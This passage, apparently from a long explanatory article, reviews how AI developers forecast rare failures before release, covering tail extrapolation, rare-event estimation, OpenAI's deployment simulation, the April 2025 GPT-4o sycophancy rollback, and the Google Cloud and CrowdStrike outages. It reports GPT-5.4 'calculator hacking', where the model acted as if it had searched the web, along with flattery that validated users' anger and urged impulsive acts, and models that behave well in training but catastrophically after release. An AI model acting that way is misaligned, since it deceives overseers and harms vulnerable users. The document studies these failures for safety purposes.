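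The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250, for the baseline. The line also underestimated the worst query less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

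The forecasts' errors varied widely around the average factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of those misses hardly matter in practice, because many of the probabilities were so small that the model would almost never produce the sentence under either the forecast or the true value. But a developer cannot tell beforehand which forecasts will be far off.

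The best-known result is that 86% of forecasts came within one order of magnitude, but it applies only to the misuse queries, and only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives this figure but not the 72%. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

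The other experiments came closer to what a developer would want to know. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, so the result no longer depended on one exact sentence. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. In some cases the worst query worked less than half the time in the test but more than half the time in deployment, and the team correctly predicted three quarters of these jumps.

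The team also wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medicine) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice on a question were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the most important case, when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

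None of these deployments was more than about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues kept them small because they needed to measure the actual outcomes, and they expect the line to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

### When the forecasts are too high or too low

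One source of error that Schwarzer and Niekum identified is chance in the ranking. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but by luck it may be a one-in-5,000 score. On a logarithmic scale, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast, which makes the forecast too high. This fits with the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. The paper's first version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls overestimating the favourable direction for safety.

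The straight-line forecast is too high if scores level off as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster. It can be far too low when deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test, because the line is then based only on the common kinds.

The problem also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the larger misses, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case in a deployment of another 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

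They propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tried this on a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, whereas ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by a similar amount.

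Such training can make a model more predictable by making it uniformly dangerous. In a version without safeguards against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk. The training also needs examples of the rare attacks, so it cannot help with kinds of failure for which the developer has none.

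### Measuring very small probabilities

The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and these are hard to measure for realistic harms. The earliest systematic work on this problem in language models came from Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024. Their task, which they called low probability estimation, was to estimate how often a given target token would be the model's most likely next token across a fixed distribution of inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes tests on very small models, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

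Two families of methods did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, the more accurate one, draws inputs that are likely to produce the target and then gives each a smaller weight to correct for the bias. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each recording into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. A thousand recordings yield a million combinations, some of which would produce the target, so the method doesn't need to find a failing input.

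ARC prefers the second family in the long run, because a failing input may be practically impossible to find. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that assuming independence tends to make estimates too high for rare events, while importance sampling often finds no failing input and returns zero. They propose a third method with less bias, but note that someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates.

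Angell and colleagues extend importance sampling to full answers from ordinary chat models. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering it (adding a fixed vector to its internal activations) and sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. They then estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer as the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

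Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in five. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 100 such answers, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original's true rate. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none contained the harmful answer.

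In tests on misuse, flattery and invented facts, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model that can judge whether an answer is harmful. It also works badly if the unsafe version of the model misbehaves differently from the original. The samples would then rarely include the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give, and the estimate would usually be too low.

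Blending the two models may be even more efficient. At each token, the program mixes the original model's scores for the possible next tokens with those of an unsafe variant. When the unsafe variant's share is large, harmful answers are common and easy to count. As its share shrinks, the logarithm of the harmful rate falls roughly in a straight line, which researchers can extend to the unmixed original. In a trial on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, they tried to predict which harmful prompts that had failed 100 times in a row would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. However, telling risky prompts from safe ones is easier than estimating the probability correctly, and the straight line is only an observation about these models.

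Two newer methods don't need an unsafe variant of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but periodically shifts sampling towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and so on, five such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The paper applies this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for answers that are far too long.

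### Do test queries resemble deployment queries?

These numbers all depend on which queries the researchers use. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study cases where they do not. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and caution that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in actual use.

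Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the probability that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But the split was random, so the two groups would have contained versions of the same questions, and the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

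OpenAI has tested the assumption on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last answer with one from a new model. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, then compared the counts with the new model's behaviour after its public release. Using real conversations reduces evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

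OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

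Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software. To isolate the effect of changing queries, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's users and from its own users. The misbehaviour rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Predictions from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. So for fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, rates on past queries are a good guide to rates on future ones.

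This is much weaker evidence about rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of query that makes up one message in a million hardly affects the rate of a common failure, but it can easily include the most dangerous query of the day. Schwarzer and Niekum proved more generally that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by an arbitrarily large amount, if the deployment is large enough.

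People who misuse a model also drop the prompts that fail and share the ones that work, so dangerous queries become relatively more common after release. Jones and colleagues mention this adaptation as a limitation, along with people finding new uses for more capable models. They suggest repeating the forecast with fresh queries during deployment. This would detect gradual changes, but it would not help if the first failure of a new kind did serious damage.

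### Failures that the test does not contain

The invented model, with its forecast of 30 harmful answers per billion queries, might also receive queries of a type the developer has never thought of, such as requests in a particular file format. If these make up one query in 10,000 and the model answers half of them harmfully, it would give 50,000 such harmful answers a day at a billion queries a day. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these queries. In that case, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast would be the same as before.

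A better curve would not solve this, because the developer would see the same scores whether or not the dangerous type existed. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need other evidence, such as a larger test, a deliberate search for unusual inputs, or knowledge of how the model works inside. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and correcting for it afterwards. They add that even this would fail if a model's new abilities created risks that old conversations do not bring out.

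Forecasting is harder when nobody has defined the failure. An elicitation probability is the probability of a specified output, so someone must specify the output before anyone can measure its probability. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been tracking it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that the search would have revealed the problem before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it involves one fairly common behaviour. Such a search also depends on the auditing model detecting the misbehaviour, and OpenAI's method often relies on the tested model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions.

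From the beginning, ARC had in mind a harder case, in which a model behaves well in training but does something catastrophic once it detects signs that it has been released. Activation extrapolation might estimate the probability of such behaviour without anyone triggering it. But ARC would still need a program that can recognise a catastrophic action, and a distribution of inputs broad enough to sometimes include the situation in which the model would act.

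## Harms that the metrics miss or that appear after the test

Even a common failure can get through testing if the company's metrics miss it or improve because of it. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward agreement too. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward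 signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to launch the model.

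*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH, and they were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important metric at the company.

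The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and before the launch it set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

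OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, weeks before HH, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

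Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such reports can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI couldn't have known either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

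### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) found that statement thin, but compared the longer one that followed to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the longer statement, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models before release.

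Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The new tests are better documented. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis. OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly.

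The models also improved. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also judged it safer, but found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Much less is known about the promise to weight long-term satisfaction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to the Times, his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had added tests for the harm, but it was still trying to raise a metric much like the one on which HH had done well.

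### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. His example was British monetary policy, but the same thing happens with product metrics. Thumbs-up ratings may track helpfulness well until developers train a model to earn them. Training then reinforces whatever earns them, including responses that don't help anyone. Using A/B tests to choose which versions to keep has a similar effect, because it favors whatever raises the score.

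Suppose a company tests many candidate models, and each model's score is the sum of its usefulness q and its flattery f, both measured relative to the average candidate. Flattery harms users in the long run, so a model's long-run value to them is q − 0.5f. Assume that q and f are independent and follow bell curves. If they vary equally among the candidates, a model that scores 2 will on average have 1 point of each. Its long-run value will then average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a real improvement over the average candidate.

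If flattery has twice the spread of usefulness, its variance is four times as large. Each part's expected share of the score is proportional to its variance, so usefulness makes up one fifth and flattery four fifths. On average, a model that scores 2 then has 0.4 points of usefulness and 1.6 of flattery, and its long-run value is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. A model that scores 4 has a value of −0.8, so a winner with a higher score does more harm. This could plausibly happen to a mature product whose candidates no longer differ much in usefulness.

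An experiment on sycophancy shows that a metric, user preference, can diverge from the goal of giving useful advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used GPT-4o to make a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. They asked 500 people to talk briefly with all three about a personal problem and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

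In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. During those weeks, average satisfaction with real-life social contact was 5.51 out of 7 among users of the sycophantic version and 5.70 among users of the neutral version. The difference is small, and social satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes. The conversations were also about decisions of doubtful wisdom, which made the study more likely to find harm. Even so, a company that tested these versions for user preference would have picked the sycophantic one without seeing that its users were less satisfied with their social contact.

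### When people mistake the measure for the goal

Surrogation is an error in thinking related to Goodhart's law, which describes what happens to a metric under pressure. Managers who surrogate come to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. *Lost in Translation* (2012), by the accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler, tested this with participants who played managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those paid according to a single measure of the strategy were more likely to act as though the measure was the strategy than those paid according to several. A 2013 paper by the same researchers found that people surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy.

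A spokeswoman for OpenAI told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show that, but people also return to things they would rather give up. Forgetting the second possibility is an example of surrogation, which means treating a metric as if it were the thing it is meant to measure.

Surrogation explains at most part of the GPT-4o launch, because some staff saw the difference between the metrics and what they stood for, and said so. OpenAI overruled them. Experts are poor at predicting A/B tests, and in Microsoft's polo shirt contest, staff who were asked to predict the metric did worse than random guessing. That record supports trusting tests over experts' predictions of the results, but it was no reason to discount OpenAI's testers, who were judging a quality that the metric left out.

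### How Google measured a delayed effect

Even the right metric can mislead if the test is too short. A search engine that shows more advertisements earns more money that day, but over the following months users may learn that the advertisements are not worth looking at and stop clicking on them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google measured this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015).

In the simplest design, Google showed one group of users a changed set of advertisements for weeks while a control group saw the usual ones. It then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what users had learned earlier.

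This design gives an answer only after the company stops the treatment. To follow the learning day by day, the team added a comparison group with different users every day. Both this group and the long-term group saw the changed advertisements, but only the long-term group was used to them. The difference between the two groups showed how much users had learned so far. Google recognised users by browser cookies. Because people delete cookies, some users in the long-term group had less exposure than it appeared, so the method probably underestimates learning.

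This can reverse a decision. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% at first, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click. Long-run revenue is then 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 times its original level, a loss of 3.4%. A two-week test would show a gain for most or all of its run.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click depended on how relevant the advertisements they had seen before were and how good the pages those advertisements linked to were. Google responded by giving quality more weight in the auction that decides which advertisements appear. It also halved the number of advertisements on mobile search, because it expected that users would become more willing to click and that this would make up for the lost revenue.

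The Google team knew in advance which habit might change and could measure it with clicks, which the company already counted. OpenAI had neither advantage with emotional reliance in early 2025.

### Holdout groups and the surrogate index

A long-term holdout group needs less foresight. The company keeps a small share of users, perhaps 1%, on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one, then compares the two groups on whatever it can measure. But it has to maintain the old software, and some users leave before the comparison, possibly including those the change affected most. The results may also come too late to be useful. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a six-month holdout for one update would still have been running when the next came out.

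The surrogate index is a way to estimate the long-run effect without waiting. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed it in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Let Y be the long-run outcome, such as whether a user is still a customer after a year, and let S be a set of short-run measures. The company first uses data on past customers to work out the average long-run outcome for each value of the short-run measures:

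h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

It then runs a short experiment and compares the average forecast for the two groups:

estimated effect = E[h(S) | new version] − E[h(S) | old version]

With a year and a half of data, this method could have estimated how a job-training programme in California affected employment over nine years.

The estimate is correct only if the change affects the long-run outcome entirely through the short-run measures, so that two users with the same short-run measures have the same expected long-run outcome, whichever version they used. The relationship between the short-run measures and the long-run outcome must also be the same in the experiment as it was among the past customers.

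Suppose a chatbot company knows that 60% of people who use its product regularly in the first two weeks are still customers after a year, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a two-week test, a new version raises the share of regular users from 40% to 45%. Unknown to the company, the new version also makes some regular users dependent on it, and after several months some of them quit in distress.

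| | Old version | New version, forecast | New version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users after two weeks | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Regular users who stay a year | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Other users who stay a year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All users who stay a year | 36% | 38% | 33.5% |

The company forecasts a gain of 2 percentage points and gets a loss of 2.5. A larger experiment wouldn't correct the forecast, because the error is in the 60% figure, which comes from customers who never used a product that caused this kind of dependence. More short-run measures would help only if one of them detects the harm within two weeks.

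Athey and colleagues suggest ways to check the assumption, such as testing whether the early measures correctly predict the effect on somewhat later outcomes. The company can also check the index against old experiments whose long-run results it knows. These checks work well for changes that resemble earlier ones, but a new kind of harm violates the assumption without showing up in any past data. The company in this example also forecasts retention rather than well-being. If dependent users stayed for years instead of quitting, actual retention would be higher than the forecast.

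### Heavy use and emotional dependence

OpenAI began studying emotional dependence on chatbots before the GPT-4o incident. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

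People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone who had a lonely month for other reasons might well have talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for people.

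At equal usage, people assigned to a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. People with equal usage in the two groups may therefore differ in other ways, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, far less than the many hours a day that some people in the Times investigation spent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of over 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over ordinary users could easily miss what happens to this small group.

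OpenAI later estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the numbers.

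These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some people in any large population have these symptoms. To find that out, OpenAI would have to compare the rates between randomly assigned groups of users. Suppose one version of a model raised the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that increase would take about 616,000 users per group, less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Mistakes in detecting the symptoms would increase that number. OpenAI still has enough users for such a test, but in April 2025 it had no count of users with these symptoms.

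### What the randomised trials show

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. The team made versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

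In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used to train AI systems overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. A metric based on return visits could make users' growing attachment look like success, because it doesn't distinguish wanting from liking.

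Attachment grew while liking declined for 23% of participants. The team estimates that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and the trial found no measurable effect of warmth, good or bad, on emotional or social health after a month.

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

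The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out, and this difference could distort the comparison. The study is still evidence that ordinary use causes some loneliness, which the earlier correlations could not establish. The benefit of stopping did not depend on daily time spent with AI, but it was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, as one would expect if the effect builds up slowly.

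When the researchers surveyed participants again two weeks after the two-week trial ended, the group that had stopped for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial, so a company that ended its experiment after the usual two weeks would have missed both.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

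The evidence for longer periods is only correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 again about a year later. People who remained more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They adjusted for the 63% who did not return, but adjustment can't fully make up for the missing data.

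Experiments have shown that warmth in a chatbot increases attachment, that sycophancy slightly lowers satisfaction with other people, and that taking AI assistants away slightly reduces loneliness. No experiment has shown that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, and a trial of a few thousand people could not detect such rare effects. The evidence for addiction is also weak. A review of 12 studies concluded that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

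### When a quick rollback is enough

OpenAI's handling of HH can also be seen as a success for metric-driven engineering, because the company withdrew the model within days, published an unusually candid postmortem and started testing for the fault. OpenAI argues that no set of evaluations will catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems and learn what matters most to users.

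This is a good reply for a harm that many people quickly notice and complain about, and that stops when the company restores the old version. HH's flattery was one example. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", HH replied that the idea had potential, which anyone could recognise as a fault.

The reply is weaker for GG, which flattered people less blatantly and was restored as the remedy. The people most affected were unlikely to complain, because they felt that ChatGPT understood them. The first strange emails arrived in March, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and the October update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by a further 65% to 80%, by OpenAI's estimate. The company did learn from experience, but it took about seven months, which was too late for the people who died in the meantime. The improvement came after OpenAI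 had defined the harm with clinicians' help and begun to count it.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who are attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

User preference may also give a company no reason to keep a safeguard. OpenAI has since worked on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, a task it calls a difficult, long-term challenge. When it tested one such measure, safety summaries, in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

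## Hidden faults that staged rollouts do not trigger

ChatGPT's harms built up while people used it, so a longer test with the right metric could have found them. A hidden fault is harder to catch. If nothing triggers it during a staged rollout, the metrics stay normal at every stage and the company installs the fault on all its machines.

Suppose the trigger occurs about once every 100 days and a rollout takes five days. The chance that the trigger occurs during the rollout is 1 − e^(−5/100), or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, every machine already has the faulty code when the trigger occurs, and they will all fail at once if it reaches them simultaneously. A 20-day rollout would raise the chance of an early warning to only 18%.

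### Google Cloud, June 2025

Customer requests to Google Cloud's computing services pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code region by region without any problems. According to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

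Service Control must have handled an enormous number of requests in those two weeks, but for this fault, n in the rule of three is the number of times the faulty code ran, which was zero. With n = 0, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁰ = 1 for any p, so the rollout gave no upper limit on how likely the new code was to fail.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a quota policy with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's database. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* relayed Google's initial analysis to customers, which attributed the policy to an automated update. Google manages quotas globally and copies policies between regions almost instantly, so the blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code looked for a value that did not exist and had no instructions for that case. In every region, Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same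 policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built an off switch, which they call a "red button", for the new checks, and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first, while us-central1, one of the largest, took up to two hours and 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects ended after 6 p.m., more than seven hours after the start, and lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

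Google blamed missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag. A feature flag lets engineers turn on a new feature for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own, and Google believes one would have exposed the fault before customers saw it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls it odd that the engineers built an off switch but no flag.

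A feature flag would have helped only if somebody had tried a policy with blank fields while the feature was still limited to a few projects. If Google had tested the feature only with complete policies and turned it on everywhere by June 12, the update would still have caused the outage. Google also promised two changes that do not depend on anyone trying such a policy early. It said it would copy policy data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, and redesign Service Control to let requests through when one of its checks fails.

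### Gradual code and instant data

The security company CrowdStrike had a larger outage on July 19, 2024. Its Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But descriptions of new attack techniques went directly to all sensors after an automatic check, because the company had to keep up with attackers.

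A new version of the program introduced the fault in February 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of description had 21 fields, while the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, as did the four descriptions that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, which worked as intended.

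In July, nearly five months after the program's release, CrowdStrike sent out a description with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The automatic check passed it because the check also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. Sensors tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. The file had affected over 8.5 million machines by the time CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

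CrowdStrike said it was confident in the July file partly because earlier updates had succeeded. But the files in those updates all had a wildcard in the last field, so no number of similar updates would have revealed the fault.

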